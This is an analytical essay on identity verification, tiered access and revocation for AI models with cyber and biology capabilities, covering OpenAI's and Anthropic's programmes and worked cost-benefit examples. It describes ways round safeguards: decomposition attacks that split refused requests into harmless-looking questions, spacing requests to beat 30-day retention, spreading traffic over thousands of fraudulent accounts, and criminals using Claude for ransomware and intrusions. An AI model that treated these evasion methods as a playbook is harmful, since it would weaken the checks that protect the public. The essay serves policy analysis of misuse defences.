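OpenAI tightened this requirement in stages. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), it told individual members who used its most capable cyber models to turn on the setting from 1 June, when passkeys stored in software were still enough. In August it was telling individual users to have a physical key by 1 September. A later version of the guidance gives existing individual users until 1 October, so OpenAI appears to have extended their deadline by a month. New applicants must register a key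 before they can begin the identity check. Organisations follow a separate process.

An applicant can complete every step and still fail. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. In August it allowed no retries or appeals, but it has since started offering some applicants another attempt. In a forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a paying user describes finishing Persona's form and then reading that either his identity couldn't be verified or his account was ineligible. Applicants who get that message can't tell whether a clearer passport photo would help.

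### Matching the check to the answer

OpenAI uses an identity check to admit people to a programme. Wybitul proposes linking verification to particular kinds of answer, so that users prove only as much about themselves as each kind requires.

The provider would first work with experts to divide a field into categories by risk. In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone can get basic knowledge. Protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer the model produces and checks whether the user has the right credential. If she doesn't, the system refuses and names the verification she needs. If it is unsure of the category, it can keep a fuller record or review the answer before sending it.

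This system is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which a bad actor splits a request that a model would refuse into ordinary questions that it would answer. By default, the system would refuse the more sensitive of those questions too, so the attacker would need a credential, not just clever wording. But, as Wybitul concedes, some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also needs, and no set of categories could separate those projects from harmless work.

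The proposed identity checks could help or hurt legitimate users, depending on whether the provider already refuses their questions. If it does, verification gives them a way to get answers, and those who don't want to verify are no worse off, assuming the provider doesn't start refusing more questions because honest users can now get answers by verifying. If the provider currently answers, the checks take away students' access to those answers without verification.

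Wybitul thinks the loss would be small. Even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries. Like Anthropic's figures for Fable, this is an average over all users, and the share could be close to 100% for a virologist.

Wybitul calls the work a high-level proposal. Its most ambitious part, which is purely theoretical, would store sensitive knowledge in separate modules inside the model. An attacker who kept the virology module off to avoid detection would then get no virology knowledge. A provider could also train a separate model for each level of access, which would be secure but impractical, or use classifiers, which companies already run.

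OpenAI built a simpler system in early 2026. Classifiers looked for signs of risky cyber activity among people using GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and sent flagged users' requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, they could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to judge single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, and hoped very few users would need to verify.

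Anthropic expanded a similar programme on 6 October 2026. Avis reports that organisations apply for one of three levels of access, that Anthropic verifies every applicant and keeps their data to watch for misuse, and that the US government takes part in reviews for the top level. Both companies sort users into a few broad levels, which is much cruder than matching each kind of answer to a credential.

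### When is it worth letting people back in?

In the invented example, the category restriction blocks 49,995 legitimate users and 80 bad actors. Suppose the company adds an identity check that readmits 90% of the blocked legitimate users and 10% of the blocked bad actors. About 5,000 legitimate users and 72 bad actors stay blocked, which reduces the number of legitimate users blocked per bad actor from about 625 to about 69.

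Each readmitted legitimate user regains a benefit of $1,000, but the check costs her $50 in time, equipment and lost privacy. The net gain across all these users is about $42.7 million. The check also readmits eight bad actors, but half of them would have found another source anyway, so it adds the harm done by four. Readmission therefore produces a net benefit only if H, the expected harm from one bad actor with access, is below about $10.7 million, a quarter of the users' net gain.

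The table compares this policy with the others from the same example.

| Expected harm from one bad actor (H) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about $200,000 | No restriction |
| $200,000 to $10.7 million | Category restriction with verification |
| $10.7 million to $95 million | Category restriction without exemptions |
| Above $95 million | Total ban |

Exemptions help most when misuse is serious but not catastrophic. When H is $1.25 million, the category restriction alone breaks even, but adding verification produces a net gain of nearly $38 million. When H is $50 million, the four extra bad actors would do $200 million of damage, far more than the legitimate users gain.

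A company that fears larger harms can still offer exemptions if it makes the check stricter, for example by asking the tester for references from past clients. If a stricter check readmitted half of the blocked legitimate users and 1% of the bad actors, exemptions would be worth offering until H reached about $59 million. Above that level, keeping out a few more bad actors matters more than readmitting thousands of legitimate users.

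These figures are based on the assumption that a verified bad actor is as dangerous as an anonymous one. In practice, he may be less dangerous because the company knows his name, or he may be more dangerous if the company trusts him enough to stop watching him closely.

### Who can't or won't pass?

People without the right documents would be overrepresented among the 5,000 legitimate users who stay blocked in the example. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimates that about 94% of people aged 16 and over in the UK hold a passport or driving licence, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Digital ID Checks For All’* (2026), which leaves about one in seventeen with neither. Ofcom made the estimate for age checks on social media, but the same people would struggle with an AI company's check.

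Others fail the check despite having valid documents. Users on OpenAI's forum complain of broken camera links and faces that the software fails to match (*The broken OpenAI Persona Identity Verification*), though nobody there has shown how common these problems are. OpenAI says on a general help page that it can't make exceptions (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

A passport also reveals its holder's nationality, so a company that collects passports could enforce an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* describes Russian users who said they lost their accounts after uploading a passport, some while living in countries where Anthropic offers its service. Others said they had passed the check with a Russian driving licence. Anthropic hadn't explained the blocks, so nationality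 may not have been the reason.

Independent researchers have fewer ways to get access than employees do. Anthropic's expanded programme accepts organisations, and individuals can apply only for the lower of OpenAI's two access levels. A freelancer whose account belongs to a client's managed workspace can't turn on the security setting that OpenAI requires, so she would need another account. Some researchers work under pseudonyms, perhaps because they expose flaws in software that their own government uses to spy on people. They would have to give up the protection of a pseudonym to get verified.

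A requirement for professional certificates would exclude people whose countries don't issue them. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these people by hand. That would be fairer, but providers would again have to do the work of judging people individually. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, so people in some places can't use it at all.

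Finally, some people could pass but refuse to try. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the same forum, one user says he cancelled his payments because he was tired of handing over his ID and later finding that it had leaked. Because he didn't attempt the check, a count of failed applications would not include him.

These people lose access when a provider adds an identity check to something that was open, but not when the provider would otherwise have refused everyone. Even in the second case, a freelancer may lose contracts to verified competitors. OpenAI added such a check for its business customers when it announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models, as Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes.

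### Can a provider check people without learning their names?

Identity checks link a person's real name to the questions she asks, which may concern an illness, a legal dispute or unpublished research. Wybitul accepts that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A leak can do lasting damage because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Pieter Arntz of the security company Malwarebytes, quoted in Freedom Bunker, points to a breach that exposed ID images of about 70,000 users of the messaging service Discord.

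Critics also fear that checks will spread. To enforce a planned British ban on social media for under-16s, Ofcom wants platforms to estimate ages from face scans and to ask for stronger proof, often a photo ID, when the estimate is too close to 16. Many adults will have to prove their age as well. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, calls this a national ID system by the back door. AI companies have mostly checked only people who want restricted help or whose accounts look suspicious, but a broader legal duty could make them check everyone.

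One reply is to let an outside company hold the documents. Anthropic says that Persona stores the IDs and selfies, that contracts limit what its partners may do with them, and that Anthropic looks at the records only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems could then steal conversations without getting the IDs as well. But the documents could still leak from the outside company, as the Discord images did from one that handled customer support. SC Media notes that users have also criticised how long Persona keeps data.

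A better reply is to reveal only the fact the provider needs. Legal 500's *Horizon Scan* (2026) explains that a website can confirm someone is over 18 without learning who she is. Similarly, a professional body could check a tester's documents once and give her a cryptographic proof that she is a member in good standing. The AI company would learn her role, which matters more than her name in deciding whether to help her write an exploit.

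But a proof without a name loses the other benefits of identity. The police couldn't trace a crime to a member, and a member banned by the AI company could come back with a fresh proof. The professional body could help enforce bans by giving each member a single fixed pseudonym for each AI company. To let the police trace crimes, it could keep a list of real names and open it only under a court order. Members would then have to trust the professional body, instead of the AI company, with their names.

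Such a scheme also needs somebody to issue the proofs. A university could vouch for a vaccine researcher, but a self-taught tester who works alone may have nobody to vouch for her.

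## Who gains and who loses under tiered access?

A provider still has to decide how much help to give a user who passes an identity check. Under tiered access, the provider offers several levels of capability or safeguards, each open to users who meet its conditions. A tester who doesn't qualify for one level gets the level below, so if the provider wrongly rejects her, she loses some capability instead of all of it.

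In the invented example without tiers, the category restriction breaks even when H, the expected harm from one bad actor, is about $1.25 million. Suppose the company gives a weaker version of the capability to everyone it would have refused. Legitimate users keep 60% of the benefit, while bad actors can do only 10% of the harm. The burden falls from $50 million to $20 million and the restriction still prevents 90% of the harm, so the break-even H falls to about $560,000.

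If bad actors could do 60% of the harm with the weaker version, the break-even H would be $1.25 million again, and at 80% it would be $2.5 million. A lower level therefore improves the tradeoff only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Tiers also require the provider to make more decisions about who gets which level of access, and it can get any of them wrong.

### OpenAI's levels

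When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI expected other developers' models to gain similar skills soon and wanted defenders to have its tools first.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more access levels and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security tasks and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May as a limited preview (*OpenAI's Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). By June, OpenAI had three levels: the main model with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals, and the specialised model. OpenAI thought the middle level could handle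 the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

The table shows the levels in late November 2026, when the programme was called Daybreak.

| Level | Who can get it | Main uses | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone who can use the model | Reviewing and patching code, planning for threats | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Assessing reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
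| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced security tests with the owner's permission, controlled vulnerability research | Those above, newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | Specialised security work | GPT-6 Cyber |

A freelancer with Blue access can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but it refuses her as often as it refuses anyone else. With GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, Blue users get fewer refusals if they work in the account of a Red-approved organisation, but not if they work alone. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users.

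At every level, users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers, and even Red users have some requests refused. OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an organisation's administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects before the safeguards are relaxed, and in OpenAI's programming app the user then has to switch it on.

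### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to selected organisations that secure important software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that there were 50 of these organisations at first and 200 later. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let them fix vulnerabilities before similar models reached the public or malicious actors.

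Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, takes applications. Until October it had a single level, which covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, and each includes the newest Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
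|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

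Every level forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without the joint review with the US government for current models.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals differently. Anthropic lets an approved individual use its most capable models for defensive work but not for writing exploits. OpenAI's Blue also restricts the kind of work, and it keeps the standard safeguards on the newest models.

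Anthropic also offers some of the benefits of Mythos to people who can't use it directly. Business customers can have it scan their own code, and security companies are building it into their products. A hospital that uses such a product might receive a list of patches, but it can't ask the model for an exploit. This is a promising way to reduce overinclusiveness, because a list of patches for the hospital's own software is far more useful to the hospital than to a criminal. But this approach doesn't help a tester whose job is to attack the hospital's systems with permission.

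OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages don't give the number of applicants refused or waiting. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Anthropic says only that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't estimate how many legitimate users each level excludes.

### Levels for biology

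OpenAI grants trusted access for biology research only to organisations. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must also confirm that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for monitoring for it. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

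Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. A student can therefore benefit if her university joins, but neither she nor a retired virologist can apply individually.

OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, only to qualified business customers in the US. Since September, eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A foreign laboratory that would have met every other condition in April therefore had to wait five months to apply because of its location. On the help page for an earlier programme, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

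Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the company's biology safeguards in place, so a hospital that needs help with both malware and biological viruses has to qualify for each separately.

### Why favour defenders?

The risk of an offensive overhang, with defenders left behind, is one reason for a strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders better AI tools than attackers have. A developer that refuses everyone can't stop a determined attacker from stealing a model, building one or using an open-weight one, but it does stop defenders who follow the rules. The strategy offers three approaches:

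- **Promote access** when the risk is low. The developer makes the capability widely available, perhaps as an open-weight model, and uses grants or early access to encourage defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** when the risk is moderate. A maker of operating systems might get almost unrestricted use. A small security firm could write a demonstration exploit but not plan an attack on a named target, and everyone else would have the normal safeguards.
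- **Deny by default** when the model could, for example, give a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a government. Only a few defenders get access, though the developer could run test attacks for others so that they benefit without using the model.

The choice of which defenders get access depends on the model's skill, how securely each defender could use it and how much other people depend on that defender. A developer should judge the model by its strongest area. If it analyses malware only as well as an apprentice but finds vulnerabilities as well as a government agency, the developer should restrict it like a government agency's tool.

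This approach can exclude the organisations that most need help. Water utilities, schools and hospitals attract many attacks but often can't afford basic security, so they may fail a test of how securely they would use a powerful model. To address this, the strategy favours software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects many others.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators, not developers, should administer the tiers. Their scheme starts by classifying AI systems:

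- Systems for learning have limited capability, and anyone can use them anonymously or download them.
- Systems for exploration serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises.
- Frontier systems, the most capable, are open only to vetted organisations, and nobody can download them publicly.

A regulator would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. This rule is cautious but could be very overinclusive. Toh and Jain put any system intended for operational use in aviation in the top tier, which, read literally, would include a simple program that schedules aircraft cleaning.

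Toh and Jain also express the idea mathematically. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). X must not exceed a limit, B, which falls as the model's capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase and rises with demonstrated safety. They give no values for B, their curves are illustrative rather than measured, and the proposal has no test results. They accept that the scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish powerful models anyway.

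### Does a head start help those who aren't selected?

The R Street Institute argues that tiered access denies the best tools to defenders who aren't selected, while attackers find other tools. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. R Street also cites tests by Aisle, a company that fixes vulnerabilities, in which small open-weight models recognised a flaw that Mythos had made famous. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which made the task easier than finding the flaw in a whole operating system.

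If public models are nearly as good as Mythos, restricting Mythos prevents little harm, but defenders who aren't given access don't lose much either. R Street's objection is strongest when attackers can find a substitute that defenders can't use, such as an open-weight model that a hospital lacks the staff to run.

R Street also argues that equal access favours defenders. A bank can scan its own source code, which an outside attacker usually can't see, and once the bank fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it.

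Who gains and who loses under tiered access depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. Suppose a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and criminals need 10 days to exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the company is exposed for 50 days. If the company gets the model 90 days earlier, it can finish the repair before the criminals start. If the company makes an operating system, hospitals that weren't selected for early access also get the repair, but nobody has checked the programs those hospitals wrote themselves.

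Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) mainly warns that if a few companies and US agencies decide who gets the best models, users have less control and other countries have reason to turn to Chinese AI. It also argues that restricting access draws attention and money away from making systems harder to attack. Software makers already struggle to patch reported flaws, yet the Trump administration proposed cutting the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027.

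A developer can restrict a model and help repair software at the same time. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. That is only a twentieth of the proposed cut, and the credits pay for the use of Claude rather than for programmers. But the Stimson Center essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mostly objects to making restrictions permanent, which a temporary head start would not do.

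OpenAI responds to the worry about power by using "clear, objective criteria" and automating decisions where it can. In April, OpenAI said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But one of its criteria, how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, requires judgement. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is more specific, though providing that evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Even if the rules were perfectly objective, a company would still be writing them.

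### Why large organisations qualify more easily

Vetting costs less per person for a large organisation. If a thorough review costs a provider $3,000, that is $40 per person for a firm with 75 testers and $3,000 for a freelancer. The provider also earns more from the firm, so it has a commercial reason to review the firm first.

Large firms are also more likely to have the right evidence. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm may need only a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, describe its services publicly, employ at least two testers with security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. A highly skilled tester who works alone can't meet the two-tester requirement. Every applicant must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and strong sign-in protection.

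Access conditions such as accreditation are proxies for skill and good security, but larger and wealthier applicants are also more likely to meet them. Accrediting a firm with 75 testers doesn't show that each tester is honest, and a freelancer with a spotless record may have no accreditation. Some conditions are also meant to protect accounts from theft, but a provider could often do that by lending small applicants a security key or a protected online workspace.

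A foreign hospital may have trouble getting access for reasons it can't control. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. A government that can order a hospital to share its account is a danger even if everyone at the hospital is trustworthy. But refusing the hospital for this reason treats its location much like nationality in an entry ban. Anthropic could reduce the burden on such hospitals by giving them the finished patches without access to the model.

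A student who wants to become a penetration tester needs to practise writing exploits, but both companies reserve help with this for organisations. She can learn with ordinary tools, as testers always have, but she will compete for jobs with people whose employers already have Red Team Access.

Individuals also have less help when something goes wrong than large customers, who can ask an account manager. In August, OpenAI removed Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply. One user says in a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that he was found ineligible after being approved for over a month. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the approval or the later rejection was wrong. He could still use ChatGPT with standard safeguards, so he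 lost less than he would have under a yes-or-no rule.

### A maintainer who works alone

Suppose a woman maintains an open-source library that thousands of programs use to open compressed files. She works alone and unpaid, in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak and no local institution has joined any of these programmes. A stranger writes to tell her that a specially made file can crash the library and perhaps let an attacker take over a computer that runs it.

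With standard safeguards, she can ask an OpenAI model to review her code and help write a patch, if OpenAI serves her country. Claude Fable 5.1 will also look for vulnerabilities in her code. This may be enough to repair the flaw. She is more likely to be refused if she asks for a file that triggers the flaw. Such a file would help her judge how urgent the repair is and confirm that her patch works.

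Daybreak Blue covers this kind of testing, but she can't get access to it, however skilled and honest she is. OpenAI says it can't approve people in places where the programme is unavailable.

Anthropic's Defense Access suits her much better, because open-source maintainers are among the people it is meant for. If Anthropic operates in her country, she can apply with a photo ID, a paid plan and a description of her work, and she may have an answer in two days. She could then use a Mythos model to check whether the flaw is real, though on the Pro plan she would pay extra for it. Anthropic would keep records of her use. If Anthropic doesn't operate in her country, she can use only what is available without approval.

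She can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red on her own. Registering a company wouldn't help much, because she would then have to either wait a year and find a second certified tester or obtain one of the proofs that established firms use. She probably doesn't need these levels to repair her own library, but she might if a bank offered to pay her to attack its systems to find out how the flaw affects them. Even with a higher level, she would need separate approval for client work, which involves naming a company officer. GPT-6 Cyber and Specialized Access are even harder for her to get, and she has little use for them.

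Other people may be able to help her. By April, OpenAI's free security scans had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. Maintainers can also apply for subsidised access, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee funding or access to a model. Anthropic's fund pays organisations that help maintainers, and one of those organisations might repair the library for her. A Glasswing member that uses the library might also find the flaw and send her a patch.

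But such a member might equally send her forty reports of possible flaws and no patches. She would then have to work out in her spare time which flaws were real, with weaker tools than the member had.

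## When does revoking access work?

Identity checks and tiers screen people before they use a model, largely by documents that a freelancer or a lone maintainer may not have. Screening mistakes matter less if the provider can also revoke access later. The provider can then admit a tester who has few documents and judge her by her conduct, which is better evidence than an application, as Cox and Posner argued about immigrants.

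If a company can revoke access, it can keep an easy entry check for a much more dangerous capability. In the running example, the identity check readmitted 44,995 legitimate users and eight bad actors, and it was worth offering as long as H, the expected harm from one bad actor, stayed below about $10.7 million. That limit assumes the eight keep their access for good. If the company can remove them once they have done a fifth of the harm they intended, the limit rises to about $53 million.

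### What has to go right

Revocation prevents harm only if all of these conditions hold:

- Somebody detects the misuse.
- Detection comes before most of the harm.
- Removal is complete, so the person keeps nothing dangerous.
- The person can't return under another name or get the same capability elsewhere.

Suppose an AI company detects each misuse with probability 0.25 and closes the account immediately. It catches a quarter of bad actors at their first misuse, a quarter of the rest at their second, and so on. A bad actor commits four misuses on average (1 divided by 0.25), including the one that is detected, but about one in eighteen commits ten without being detected.

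How much harm revoking access prevents depends on how many misuses the user had planned. The table assumes that each misuse does the same harm and that the company always detects a misuse too late to stop it.

| Misuses planned | Average number carried out | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 32% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 96% |

A fraudster who writes scam messages every day belongs near the bottom of the table. Someone who needs a single answer to finish a weapon belongs in the top row, where revocation helps only if the fear of losing an account deters him. A classifier might block his request beforehand, but that would bring back the category restriction.

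Revoking a bad actor's access has no benefit if he can soon return. If he misuses each account four times before it is banned, and can open nine more after the first ban, he can commit 40 misuses in all. Revocation is therefore much more useful when the provider has verified its users' identities.

### Guns, visas and hosted models

Since 2006 California has kept a database of people who bought guns legally, later lost the right to have them, and didn't give them up. Some had been convicted of a felony, for example, and others were under a restraining order. Officials know who these people are and which guns they bought, so the hard part is getting the guns back.

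The California Department of Justice (2026) reports that its agents made 26,000 contacts in 2025 and recovered 1,437 guns, or about one for every 18 contacts. Agents found 59 guns in two searches, in Ventura and San Bernardino counties. The department also removed a record 10,746 people from its list of gun owners who are banned from having guns. That is more than seven times the number of guns recovered, so most of these people must have left the list without agents taking a gun from them. They may have sold their guns or handed them to local police, or their bans may have ended.

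California's backlog of prohibited gun owners has shrunk slowly. On 1 January 2023 the list held 23,869 people, compared with 24,509 a year earlier, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California backlog persists on illegal guns* (2023). At that pace, clearing it would take about 37 years. The next annual report still listed more than 23,000 people, according to *Despite modest progress California still lists more than 23000 prohibited gun owners*. When the department announced its 2025 results, it gave the number of people removed but not the number who remained.

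California's list therefore lets the state identify gun owners who are no longer allowed to have guns, but the state often fails to take those guns away. A man under a new restraining order may be most dangerous in the weeks before agents come for his gun. Even after they take it, he may be able to get another from a friend, though a background check should stop him from buying one from a licensed dealer.

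Revoking a visa works well while its holder is abroad, because border officers can turn her back when she arrives. Once she is inside the country, cancelling the visa does not make her leave, and officials have to find her before they can remove her. Many visitors overstay even though their permission to stay ends on a known date, without anyone having to detect anything. Revocation also comes too late to stop a visitor who plans one attack and gives no sign of it beforehand.

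Access to a hosted model is the easiest of the three to revoke. The user never has a copy of the model, so the provider can end his access in seconds without finding him. But he keeps whatever the model has already made for him. In 2025 a criminal used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 a copy. PC Gamer's *The vibes are bad because 'vibe hacking' is real* reports that Anthropic banned his account, but the ban didn't remove the copies his buyers already had.

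Detection may also be slow compared with how fast an AI model works. In September 2025 Anthropic began to suspect that Chinese state hackers were using Claude against about 30 organisations. According to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. The hackers succeeded against only a small number of their targets. The bans may have stopped some of the attacks, but others may have failed for other reasons.

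Large organisations can get round bans by spreading their work over many accounts. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to improve its own models, in more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*. (Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.) Closing one account would have cut that traffic by less than 0.03% on average. Closing all of them would have stopped the copying, but Anthropic couldn't have recovered the answers already collected.

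### Legitimate users removed by mistake

Suppose the company in the running example wrongly revokes access for 0.1% of legitimate users each month. Over a year, about 1.2% of them lose access, or about 540 of the 44,995 whom the identity check readmitted. Even if the company also catches all eight bad actors, it removes about 67 legitimate users for each bad actor.

This ratio is much better than that of the original category, which blocked 625 legitimate users for each bad actor. But losing access can be worse than never having had it, as with immigrants whom a government removes after several years. A tester who never had the model would have planned her work without it, while one who loses it halfway through a contract may miss the deadline.

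In August 2026, for example, OpenAI removed some individual accounts from Daybreak Blue because of a technical issue. On 19 August one user wrote on the company's forum that everything had worked until the day before. OpenAI called the issue "our error" and told the affected users to verify again.

OpenAI didn't accuse these users of misuse, but they had to reapply to correct the error. It reviewed each new application under its current requirements and didn't promise to restore anyone's access. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user whom OpenAI found ineligible when he reapplied says support staff told him they couldn't reset his verification, restore his earlier approval or change the new result.

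If the technical issue had let in people who never passed a proper check, OpenAI had a reason to act quickly. It could still have avoided cutting off most properly verified users by giving accounts with a record of ordinary use a few days to verify again. When a provider finds a fault in its own verification process, it has no new evidence of misuse, so it is usually safe to warn users before revoking their access.

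OpenAI gives users more help when the problem is their account security. If a Daybreak member turns off the required security setting, she gets a notice that lets her find out what changed. She can fix this and apply again, but she has to repeat the identity check and OpenAI may still refuse her. In the meantime, she keeps her ordinary ChatGPT account and old conversations.

Giving reasons to someone suspected of an attack is harder, because a criminal who learns what gave him away can avoid it next time. But a provider can identify the conduct without revealing its detection method. If it tells a security tester that it suspended her for probing a particular bank's website, she can reply with the contract in which the bank hired her. She would have to guess what evidence would help if the provider told her only that she broke the usage policy.

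Imperfect appeals still help. Suppose reviewers restore 90% of the legitimate users who were wrongly removed and are fooled by 10% of the bad actors. Then about 54 of the 540 legitimate users remain without access, and about one of the eight bad actors regains it. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile again depends on H. The company could also watch restored accounts more closely for a while.

Speed matters to both the provider and the user. A provider that sees an attack under way should suspend the account before hearing the user's explanation, just as a judge can issue a temporary red flag order before hearing from the gun owner. The suspension could end automatically after a set time unless a person has reviewed it. The provider could also let a suspended tester download her notes so that a colleague can finish the work.

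### Watching everyone who gets in

A provider can't detect misuse in conversations it never examines, and it often has to look back at old ones. Twenty requests to explain how the same bank's login page works may be strong evidence of misuse, even though a single request is weak evidence. The need to find such patterns was one of Anthropic's reasons for its 30-day retention rule for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

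Revocation therefore moves part of the burden from the people a provider excludes to the people it admits. A researcher who is admitted can use the model but has to let the company store her work, which she wouldn't have to do if she were excluded. In the running example, the company would keep the conversations of about 5,600 legitimate users for each bad actor it had readmitted.

These records can be sensitive, since a tester's conversations may describe a flaw in a hospital's systems weeks before the hospital repairs it, and anyone who stole them would know where to break in. Deleting records after 30 days limits what a thief can take at any one time, but it also limits what the provider can detect. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every five weeks never has two on file together. Keeping records for a year would expose him, but it would also keep twelve times as much of everyone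 else's work in storage.

Some organisations can't accept monitoring as a condition of access. A hospital whose rules forbid it to store patient data with an outside company may have to do without the model. Monitoring would then exclude a legitimate user, just as a rule barring a whole category of users would. Anthropic's planned system could help such a hospital because it keeps the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

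OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to customers who don't want it to store their data. When it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, it treated approval for the model and a customer's retention settings separately. For the newer GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised security model, a project that uses Zero Data Retention must also set up an extra safety arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

Monitoring may still be worth its cost. Suppose each of the 44,995 readmitted users would pay $20 to avoid having her conversations stored, and each of the 540 whom the company wrongly removes loses the full $1,000. The total cost is about $1.4 million. If revocation prevents 80% of the harm from the four bad actors who have no other source, its benefits exceed its costs once H exceeds about $450,000. If bad actors need only one misuse, revocation prevents harm only through deterrence, and storing the conversations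 has very little benefit.

### When a banned user can go elsewhere

Revoking access helps only against bad actors who can't find a substitute, whose share is s in the inequality. Open-weight models reduce that share. But Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, argues in *AI is knocking on banks' doors* that banning these models outright would obstruct researchers who use them to find and repair flaws.

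In the South Korean bank hacks, CrowdStrike traced a hacker through files he had left open on the internet. At least nine banks have disclosed that they were targets or have been named as targets in local media, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

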